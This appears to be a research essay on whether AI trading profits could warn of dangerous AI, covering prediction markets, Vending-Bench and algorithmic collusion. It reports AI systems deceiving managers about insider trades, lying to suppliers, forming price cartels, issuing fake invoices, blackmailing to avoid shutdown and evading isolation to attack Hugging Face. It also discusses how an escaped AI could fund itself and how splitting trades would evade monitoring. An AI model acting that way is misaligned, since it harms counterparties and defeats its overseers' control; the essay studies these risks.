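| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

On Polymarket the average loss was only 1.1%, but that average covers a single month and includes a model that never traded. The models also traded far less there. On Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list that included weather, sports and cryptocurrency, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange for markets that suited their abilities. FutureSearch avoids sports and cryptocurrency, where specialists have better data, and markets where insiders may know the answer.

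Trading costs may explain part of the losses. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell at only 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake. If it did this with its whole account six times, it would lose about 22% without a bad forecast. Costs can't explain all of the losses, since Grok 4.1 Fast traded least on Kalshi and lost most. It won only 15% of its settled bets in the first five weeks.

Win rates can mislead because they don't account for the price of each bet. GLM-4.7 won about one bet in ten on Polymarket and almost broke even, which is possible for a trader who buys long shots at around 10 cents. Grok 4.20 won 71% of its settled bets there but lost money.

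These results show that the ordinary models of early 2026 couldn't beat Kalshi unaided, but they are weaker evidence about specialised systems. The leaders in Metaculus's spring tournament added elaborate research and checking to the same kinds of models, while none of the simple bots that Metaculus runs reached the top ten.

### From $35 to $2 million

Some owners of specialised systems report large profits. At a prediction-market conference in June 2026, the founder of a start-up, which Astral Codex Ten identifies as Preseen, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another firm, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%, but that lead had mostly faded by August.

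Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months means multiplying it by about 57,000, or doubling it about every two weeks. Luck alone would rarely do this. In a market with fair prices, a trader with no skill has at most a one in N chance of multiplying their money by N, however they bet. So at most about one unskilled trader in 57,000 would succeed, and trading costs would make it rarer still. Kalshi may well have that many customers, but few are likely to keep staking all their winnings.

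The story depends on the founder's own account, and Alexander, who believes it, gives no trading records. It would also be weaker evidence if the founder had added money along the way or had run many accounts and mentioned only the best. But Preseen has done well in contests that others scored. Besides coming third in the Metaculus Cup, it had two bots among the top five of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament, and it beat every human in a contest on financial questions. Skill is therefore the more likely explanation, if the figures are right.

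Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, which would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. The strategy had reached its capacity, and alpha decay had begun. The $2 million was also a small trading profit, thousands of times less than Medallion made in a typical year of the 2010s.

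The profit doesn't require superhuman foresight either. Alexander points out that many people beat prediction markets, but a person may spend hours finding and analysing a mispriced contract, then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do the same work on hundreds of markets a week, and FutureSearch estimates its own cost at about 60 cents a question. An AI that forecasts no better than a good human could therefore earn a lot while the mispricings lasted, and its record would reflect the amount of work it did more than exceptional insight.

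An AI that searches many markets for its largest disagreements with the price will find its own worst errors along with the market's. The top entry on FutureSearch's list in February was a contract on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. With two days of the month left, the price was 6% and the AI's forecast was 45%. Traders who had been counting launches may well have been better informed. FutureSearch treats large disagreements as a reason to read the research, not as automatic bets, and the list doesn't show whether betting on them would have made money.

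### How much better forecasts could get

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple tools. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that such events have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already near the limit. If so, even a superintelligence could not do much better than people on the same questions.

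They believe that, in the earlier formula, most of a good forecaster's remaining Brier score comes from q(1 − q) and little from the forecaster's error. The dispute is hard to resolve by argument because nobody can observe q. An election that looks like a coin toss to every analyst might be fairly predictable to someone who could infer more from the same polls, speeches and local news.

Daniel Reeves, who also expects a limit, relies on a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% more accurate for film revenues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make their games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than guessing 50% every time.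 On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the base rate by 0.13, so the limit for sports can't also apply to world events.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%. To estimate how far, he supposes that the best possible AI improves on people by as much as some earlier advance did. On his scale, professional forecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The last column shows the average probability the AI would give to events that do happen, when the market price is 50%.

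| Assumed size of the improvement | AI's highest score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to the best programs | 85 | 62% |

He calls these rough calculations and says that he relied on AI for some of the inputs. A forecast of 54% also sounds like a trivial gain, but it would be worth a fortune to a trader. Suppose that on questions priced at 50%, the AI always says either 64% or 36%, and that it is right about the odds. Of the events that happen, it will have given 64% to 64 in every 100 and 36% to the other 36, so its average forecast for them is

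0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

Each contract it buys for 50 cents is then worth 64 cents on average, a gain of 28% before costs. An average forecast of 62%, the top of Alexander's range, gives a gain of about 49% by the same calculation. Either gain would be extraordinary, but it would last only until the AI's own trades moved the prices.

The dispute matters for the warning sign because a low limit on forecasting accuracy would hide differences in ability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a vastly superhuman AI might forecast elections only about as well as a good human team, and its profits would be weak evidence of its other abilities. If Alexander is right, an AI could achieve a forecasting record that no human team could match.

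Alexander expects the trend to give a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later. Leveling off around the human level would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while continued improvement by AI systems would count against them. The Metaculus seasons can't yet separate these outcomes. The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and then by only one point in summer, but Wilson found the summer change too small to distinguish from chance. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring, a bot team with a true lead of two points would typically need about 330 questions to reach a t-statistic of 2. Metaculus used 99 that season.

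A plateau could also mean that AI developers had run out of ideas while the events themselves remained predictable. One way to check is to add a different AI's forecasts to those of the best humans and the market. If the score still improves, neither the humans nor the market had reached the limit of what could be predicted. In spring 2025, combining forecasts from Bridgewater's system with prices from heavily traded markets gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, even though the system by itself was less accurate than the prices.

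## Evidence on whether trading profit goes with dangerous abilities

If trading profit is a sign of danger, the models that earn the most should also tend to be the most capable of harm. Researchers don't seem to have measured both in the same models, but some have compared forecasting or trading results with general capability, which is a rough stand-in for the ability to do harm.

### Capability scores and earnings

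The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between this score and forecasting accuracy among 23 models on ForecastBench. In a random pair of these models, the higher-scoring one would be the better forecaster about three times in four. *ForecastBench-Sim* also tested models on events in a simulated world, which they can't have read about in training. The correlation there was 0.63 at the forecast horizon where it was strongest, and somewhat lower across all horizons.

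Language models' forecasts have also improved steadily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* puts the improvement at about 0.016 Brier points a year, and reports that the general public's median forecast fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench within a year. A LessWrong post, *forecasting ai forecasting*, reports that in the original ForecastBench paper, accuracy rose with models' scores on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena.

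In Yu and colleagues' 50-day trial of 21 models, the rank correlation between LMArena scores and stock returns was 0.054, which is practically zero. On Polymarket the correlation was −0.38, so the models that people liked best tended to lose more.

Noise could hide a real link in the stock results. When luck affects a measurement, it pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in returns that reflects skill)

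Suppose trading skill correlates with capability as strongly as forecasting accuracy does (0.68), and a fifth of the variation in the models' returns reflects skill. The expected correlation between returns and capability is then 0.68 × √0.2 ≈ 0.30. With only 21 models, chance would still produce a correlation of 0.05 or less about one time in seven. If skill accounted for only a twentieth of the variation, the expected correlation would be 0.15.

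The Polymarket result could also be due to chance, since a correlation that large would arise about one time in eleven if there were no link. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the models often made the same bets. On one day in October 2025, most of them switched their bets from "no" to "yes" on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, without profiting.

The Polymarket returns had more to do with restraint than with intelligence. Of the 21 models, six kept the yearly volatility of their accounts below 50%. Four of those six made money, and none of the other 15 did. Some of the largest swings came from models designed to reason at length before answering.

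This is what we would expect if none of the models' forecasts added anything to what the price already reflected. Suppose each trade costs 2% of the amount traded. A model that turns over its whole account ten times will lose about 18%, while a worse forecaster that turns over its account only twice will lose about 4%. The ranking by profit is then the reverse of the ranking by forecasting ability. Forecasting scores can rise for years without affecting profits, until a model's forecasts add something that the price doesn't already reflect.

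Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between models' returns on stocks and their returns on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return, at 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. This counts somewhat against the idea that trading skill carries over to other tasks, although two noisy rankings would have a correlation close to zero even if it did.

More capable models may not always forecast better either. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that they make worse forecasts "when it matters most". Its tests include American measles counts from before the vaccine. If something similar happens in markets, a model could forecast better than its predecessor on most questions and still lose money in the few episodes that decide a trader's record.

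### Running a business instead of a portfolio

Business simulations are a less noisy test of earning ability because researchers can run the same year several times. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, runs one called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Andon Labs finds that the best balance has risen by $822 a month as newer models have come out, and a straight-line fit explains 95% of the variation.

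Andon Labs draws the line only through models that set a new record, and records can only rise, so that fit looks better than it is. Other models don't follow the line nearly as well. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that these two models have the highest scores on Epoch's index. But Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model identified the task as a test and recalled the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated this as a possible trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

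With real money, doing very little has been the best strategy so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and made no sales. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Its funeral-programme business had both the highest revenue ($338) and the largest loss ($503).

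Astra ranked first despite having turned paying customers away, so the ranking alone could mislead readers about its business ability. Three days is also too short for most companies to become profitable. But the results make it hard to argue that the most capable public models of late 2026 could already earn large sums unaided.

### Collusion without communication

High returns can also come from collusion. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several AI traders knew an asset's value before trading. They traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and investors who ignored information about the asset's value. A market maker then set the price.

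If the informed traders compete hard, their orders move the price close to the true value and leave little profit. They would all earn more if each traded cautiously, but then any one of them could gain by trading more. The AI traders could not communicate, and each saw only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. They still learned to trade cautiously and earn more than competitive traders would. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened.

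When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's true value, the AIs learned a strategy based on punishment. Each traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level that caution would produce. If the price moved too far from that level, they all started trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits and so discouraged any of them from trading aggressively first.

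With more random trading or more efficient prices, punishment no longer works, because the traders can't both detect a deviation from the price and keep their own trades from moving it too much. The AIs colluded anyway because of a flaw in how they learned. In simplified form, each AI updated its estimate of what a strategy earns like this:

new estimate = (1 − r) × old estimate + r × latest profit

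Here r is the forgetting rate, the weight given to the latest result. Suppose cautious trading always earns $10, while aggressive trading earns either $32 or a loss of $8 with equal probability, an average of $12. An AI with r = 0.2 starts with the correct estimate of $12. A single loss lowers it to 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8 = $8, so the AI switches to cautious trading. Since it no longer trades aggressively, it gets no new results to correct the estimate. If it earns $32 instead, the estimate rises to $16 and the AI keeps trading aggressively, but two losses in a row would then bring the estimate below $10.

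The AIs therefore abandon aggressive strategies permanently after bad luck, while good luck only delays this. When all the AIs have this bias, they all trade too cautiously and profit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity" and found that profits rose with the forgetting rate.

Dou and colleagues also argue that a trader would have reason not to adopt a better algorithm, because rivals would respond by upgrading theirs until hardly any profit remained. In such a market, unusually high returns would go with unusually simple AI.

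In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou and Goldstein say that collusion through punishment mostly takes money from investors who ignore information, such as amateurs who buy after a price has fallen because they expect it to recover. Collusion through faulty learning mostly takes money from noise traders. Collusion is easier when the AIs use the same algorithm, but they don't need to be identical.

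Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the AIs had no agreement or intent. This complaint about the word is reasonable. It matters for safety because an AI that plots with its rivals is more worrying than one that underestimates a risky strategy, although other investors lose the same amount in both cases.

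These simulations are also weak evidence of how fast collusion would develop in a real market. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) studied two simulated shops whose prices were set by AIs. The AIs could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations neither could gain by briefly undercutting the other. That many periods would take about five weeks at one decision a minute, or 137 years at one a day. The shops' customers and costs also stayed the same throughout, unlike those of real traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that shared mistakes may be a more immediate concern. Markets can cope with many naive traders if their errors are independent, but AI traders that run on the same model may all make the same error.

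### From insider trading to fraud

Language models can break rules knowingly. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a portfolio for an invented firm. The firm's management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, and a colleague then mentioned an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often bought the shares and usually gave its manager a false reason, such as market trends.

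In a real market, a trade like this would probably add to the AI's alpha. An investigator who looked only at the returns might mistake it for excellent judgement and miss the worrying fact that the model deceived its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, and Apollo's scenario put unusual pressure on it, so the result is best read as an early demonstration that a model could behave this way.

Later models have behaved badly in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code or assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents. In the team's earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These scenarios differ from Apollo's, so they can't show whether newer models would be more or less likely to trade on a tip.

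### What the vending-machine operators did

Vending-Bench allows a more direct comparison, since Andon Labs publishes both how much each model earned and how it behaved. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. The balances below come from games each model played alone. Collusion took place in the Arena, a separate contest where several models run vending machines at the same location.

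| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

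GPT-6 Astra was the most profitable of the five models and also the most honest. Judging danger by profit would have ranked it as the most dangerous and Opus 5.5 as the least. Five models are too few to conclude that honesty increases profit, but the comparison shows that a model can earn the most without lying.

Lying did sometimes increase profits. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It had asked for a price of $1.00 and been refused, but it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Profits from such lies look the same in a bank balance as profits from skilful negotiation.

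A model that behaves better may earn less for other reasons. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 gave up most of the misconduct of earlier Claude models, such as lying about refunds, and earned less than Opus 4.7. But at its highest setting, it also used about five times as many words of reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of memory more often and had to summarise its notes. Andon Labs suspects that forgetting partly explains the lower earnings. At a lower setting, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

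The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations. In Vending-Bench, the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. This is more worrying than a false quote because the model was planning to gain lasting power over someone else.

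Some news reports have confused the link between misconduct and profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 reached its record balance of $11,182 while breaking agreements with rival agents, but the model set that record in a solo test. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, distinguishes that test from the Arena. In the July Arena round, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed also reports that the accounts of collusion appeared five days after Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model. A test with money at stake may therefore reveal behaviour that other safety tests miss, provided someone reads the agents' emails.

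Misconduct can also fail to earn anything. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in fake invoices. Most of the invoices came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which billed strangers for work it had never done after email providers blocked its messages. The agents earned no revenue at all, so an alarm based on profit would have stayed silent throughout. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.)

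### Trading as a model of AI risk

Some writers on AI risk consider algorithmic trading one of the most realistic examples of how AI could become dangerous. In the usual example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. A trading firm is more likely than a paperclip factory to own the world's best AI, because it has the money to pay for it. The firm's goal is also easy to express as a number, but that number doesn't measure harm to anyone else, as the vending-machine results illustrate on a small scale.

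Critics reply that the largest profits come from building a company around a product that changes the world, so a powerful AI that wanted money would want to do that rather than trade. An AI that could only buy and sell shares would have to become extremely capable before it could influence the world through prices alone. The secret team in Tegmark's story chose products over shares for a similar reason. The Medallion fund made about $7 billion in a typical year of the 2010s, and several technology companies now earn more than ten times as much.

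The critics also doubt that the most powerful AI would be involved in trading. They argue that the fastest traders have no time to consult a large model, and that slower ones compete with people who are unusually good at predicting the future. The argument about speed is weak, because a large model can design and adjust a fast trading program in the background. The argument about competition has held up well so far. But Make Me a Million-Bench also weakens the critics' case, because it found that the best public models cannot yet build even a small profitable company. An AI might for a time be good enough to profit from prediction markets, as Preseen's founder says his AI did, and still be bad at running a business.

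### Dangerous abilities that came first

A warning sign is most useful if it appears before the danger. AI systems have already shown some abilities that developers treat as dangerous, so we can check whether market dominance came first. The table lists several of these events alongside the public results of AI traders and businesses.

| Date in 2026 | Dangerous abilities | Earning money |
|---|---|---|
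| January–March | | Six models lose 16% to 31% on Kalshi |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | |
| August | | FutureSearch's one-year portfolio shows no clear evidence of skill |
| September | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test | |
| November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | |
| December | | Andon Labs reports losses at all 15 AI-run businesses |

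The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the clearest case of AI agents carrying out an attack that required no market foresight. No trading record would have given Hugging Face any warning of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

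A model can behave better without becoming less capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, inspired by the incident, of whether a model given a very hard task will attack something it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The same announcement reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, so the newer model was better at hacking but stayed within its permissions in this test.

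Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence about the order of events. Its threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, but the threshold also applies to a speed-up that Anthropic only expects. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, the company said it based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

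AI might learn to hack before it learns to trade profitably because hacking is easier to practice. Developers can have a model attempt the same practice break-in thousands of times, and a computer can check immediately whether it got in. They can't have the model trade through next year's stock market over and over. A hacker also needs to find only one mistake by one company, while a trader has to outdo the whole market.

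An exceptional AI trader could still have existed in private before July 2026, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because only its owner would have known about the profits. For hacking at least, anyone who had waited for public evidence of AI beating the markets would have learned of the danger too late.

Trading success may still come before other dangers. An AI carrying out a long plan against people trying to stop it would need to predict their reactions, and that ability might produce trading profits before anyone used it to cause harm. The events of 2026 give no evidence either way, because the agents at Hugging Face pursued a short-term goal.

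### What the money would buy

Trading income can also make an AI or its owner more dangerous, whatever it indicates about ability. With enough money, someone can buy computing power, data and other companies, hire people or pay for political influence. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office and described the shop as a test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

Computing power is the easiest to price. A full run of Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of business and takes at least 3,000 messages, costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The $2 million that Preseen's founder says his AI made on Kalshi would therefore pay for about 19,000 runs with the cheaper model or 2,500 with the better one. That is a lot of AI work for one person to command, but $2 million is a small sum for a large company or a government, so the money alone would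 not make its owner unusually powerful.

An AI trader that earned more than its computing cost could pay for additional copies of itself, but the capacity of its strategy would soon limit this growth. If a strategy can earn at most $10 million a year, a second copy that trades the same way adds almost nothing. The copies would have to find other profitable strategies or do something other than trading. The agents that Bottleneck Labs tested used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing.

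An AI acting on its own would also need somebody to hold the money. The businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench had bank accounts and payment cards only because Andon Labs supplied them, and identity checks were still an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. The more honest models were therefore less independent, and an AI that used cryptocurrency or was willing to lie would have fewer of these problems.

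Human owners face almost none of these obstacles, so trading profits are likely to increase the power of people who control AI before they give an AI power of its own. The main exception is an AI that has escaped its developer's control and taken a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. It could use trading profits to rent computers and keep running. A few thousand dollars a month might be enough at first, and profits that small would be much harder to notice than a record like Medallion's.

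## Market returns as a monitoring signal and as a capability evaluation

A regulator or safety institute could use trading profit as a warning either by watching real markets for a trader whose profits nobody can explain, or by having a model trade or forecast under controlled conditions. Watching markets might catch a system that its developer had kept secret, but only if somebody can see the profits.

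### Who would notice a secret winner

Market makers would probably notice first. These firms continuously offer to buy and sell, and earn the gap between their two prices. A market maker loses money when its customers know more than it does, because the price rises soon after it sells to them. If these losses grew, the firm would suspect that somebody well informed was trading. But exchanges usually hide traders' names, so the firm couldn't tell one brilliant trader from fifty good ones. Mollick's claim that traders would be the first to know is most plausible if it means only that they would be the first to detect well-informed trading.

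If a secret AI took $1 billion a year from other traders, or about $83 million a month, even their losses would be easy to miss. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that Jane Street, the largest market maker, lost about 180 times that monthly amount in July 2026 alone. Some of that loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies, and some from bets on Asian shares.

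Brokers see much more of a fund's activity than rivals do, because they lend to the fund and hold its positions. According to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* (2026), three banks demanded more cash from Situational Awareness at the end of July, when its portfolio was roughly four times as large as its investors' own money. With that much borrowing, a 17% fall in the holdings would cost investors two thirds of their money, and the fund did lose about 67% that month. Six days before the banks acted, it had reported a 439% gain for the first half of the year. The banks could see that borrowing had magnified the gain, but when a client uses several brokers, each sees only some of its positions and borrowing.

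The public mostly has to rely on quarterly filings. American managers with at least $100 million in listed shares have long had to publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. These filings leave out bets on falling prices and positions opened and closed within the quarter, so they would reveal little about a fast trader like Medallion. Situational Awareness's filing for early 2026 showed a portfolio of $13.7 billion. Accounts of its later peak range from about $20 billion to $45 billion, partly because journalists confused the investors' money with the larger positions it supported. Outsiders who can't agree on the size of the most famous AI fund have little hope of working out an anonymous fund's returns.

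Other public documents are even less useful. Jane Street's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) lists order types, trading venues and payments per hundred shares. It shows where orders went, but not whether anyone made money.

### What regulators could find in their own records

Regulators have better data. In the United States, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day has to register as a large trader, and brokers attach the trader's ID number to their trading records. A separate database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, tracks orders for American shares and options from start to finish and links them to customer accounts.

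With these records, a regulator could in principle estimate every account's profits and look for results that luck can't explain. The threshold would have to be high, because among a million unskilled traders with unrelated results, the luckiest would be expected to reach a t-statistic of about 4.9. An account with a Sharpe ratio of 5 would typically pass that level within about a year, and one with a ratio of 2 would take about six years.

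A careful owner could avoid this search by dividing the AI's trades among many accounts. If an AI with a Sharpe ratio of 5 spread its unrelated bets evenly over 25 accounts, each account would have a ratio of

5 / √25 = 1

A regulator would then see 25 fairly good but unremarkable traders. It could find the pattern only by discovering that the same person controlled all the accounts. If an AI traded currencies, cryptocurrency or foreign shares, much of its activity would also be missing from these American records.

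The records also don't show whether a person or some kind of program decided on a trade. European rules come closer, because since 2018 they have required firms to include in their transaction reports a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision. The code distinguishes one program from another within a firm, but it doesn't show whether the program is a simple formula or a language model that could also write malware.

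### Jane Street as a test case

Jane Street shows how ambiguous market outperformance can be as a warning sign. Its trading revenue rose from $10.6 billion in 2023 (The Star, *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul*, 2024) to $39.6 billion in 2025, and before July 2026 it had gone about a decade without a losing month. Someone watching for a superhuman trader would have had good reason to look at the firm because of this record.

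The growth has ordinary explanations. Sen (2026), reporting for Reuters, attributes the 2025 record to volatile markets and to a rise in the value of the firm's stakes in private companies, including Anthropic. In a later Reuters story, Sen (2026) adds that machine-assisted strategies that hold positions for minutes to days did well in early 2026. Better AI may have contributed to those strategies, but nobody outside the firm can calculate how much, so outsiders can't tell from the revenue figures whether there was a breakthrough in forecasting.

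Jane Street is also becoming harder to monitor. Trading firms of this kind publish little, and The Star notes that their results often come out when they borrow. Jane Street's July loss became known through such a deal, but the deal moved its debt from public markets to a small group of private lenders, so fewer people will receive its accounts in future. 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* reports that the firm was willing to pay noticeably more interest to disclose less.

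Regulators sometimes act against a conspicuously successful trader. In 2025, India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a share index, which the firm denies. Disruption Banking (2025) reports that Jane Street later complained that the regulator was withholding documents. The profits had come to light in 2024 because Jane Street sued a rival hedge fund and two former employees over an allegedly stolen strategy. Employees who change jobs may therefore reveal more about secret winners than market data does. An AI lab that traded in secret would run the same risk of exposure unless very few of its staff knew.

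### How much a secret trader could earn

Whether a lab would want to keep such a system secret depends partly on how trading income compares with sales. The table compares 2025 trading revenue, taken from Sen, with the annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue of the two leading AI labs. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

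| Company | Main business | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selling AI | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| OpenAI | Selling AI | $40 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| Jane Street | Trading | $39.6 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | Trading | About $12.3 billion |
| Citadel Securities | Trading | About $12.2 billion |

At its latest rate, Anthropic earns slightly more than the three trading firms together did in 2025. Jane Street has grown since then, and by mid-August 2026 it had passed $40 billion for the year despite its July loss. A year earlier, the trading firms were far ahead. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while Jane Street had earned $10.1 billion in the second.

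Trading still has higher profit margins. Jane Street's margin before interest, tax and similar items was 70% in 2023. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter of 2026, and without the adjustments it lost $567 million, mainly because of computing costs. Its adjusted operating profit was running at a rate of about $10 billion a year. A trading business with a 70% margin would need about $14.6 billion in revenue to match that, more than the 2025 revenue of either Hudson River or Citadel Securities.

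A lab would have to build one of the world's most profitable trading firms from nothing just to equal the profit from its existing customers. Accurate forecasts alone might not be enough, because much of a market maker's revenue depends on fast connections, large capital reserves and the trust of the institutions that trade with it.

However, a lab could do both by selling one model and trading with a better one that it hasn't released. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If holding back a better model for one quarter cost it half of that growth, it would lose only about $0.4 billion in adjusted profit, and a model that trades well in secret might earn more than that.

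The larger cost would be to the company's value. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it lists its shares, or about 20 times its yearly revenue at the latest rate. At that multiple, losing $2.7 billion of quarterly sales would reduce the company's value by over $200 billion. A lab would need enormous trading profits to make up for this, and it couldn't show them to investors without revealing the secret.

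Selling shares to the public also makes trading profits harder to hide. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, describes the filing that first opened the company's finances to outsiders. A lab would have to report billions of dollars in trading profit in such filings, unless a separate company controlled by the lab's owners did the trading.

A hedge fund with its own AI researchers has more reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to keep quiet about a model that beats the market. It has no AI customers to lose, and it already has brokers, data and a ready explanation for large profits. DeepSeek is one counterexample. It grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer but publishes its models for anyone to download, including one that made money in Alpha Arena's first season. High-Flyer may still keep its best trading models private.

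### What financial authorities look for

Financial authorities have paid much attention to AI, mostly because it might destabilise markets. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, said its main worries included dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, poor data and models, and many firms making the same trades at once. A second report in October 2025 proposed indicators for tracking these risks and found that most authorities had only begun to monitor them.

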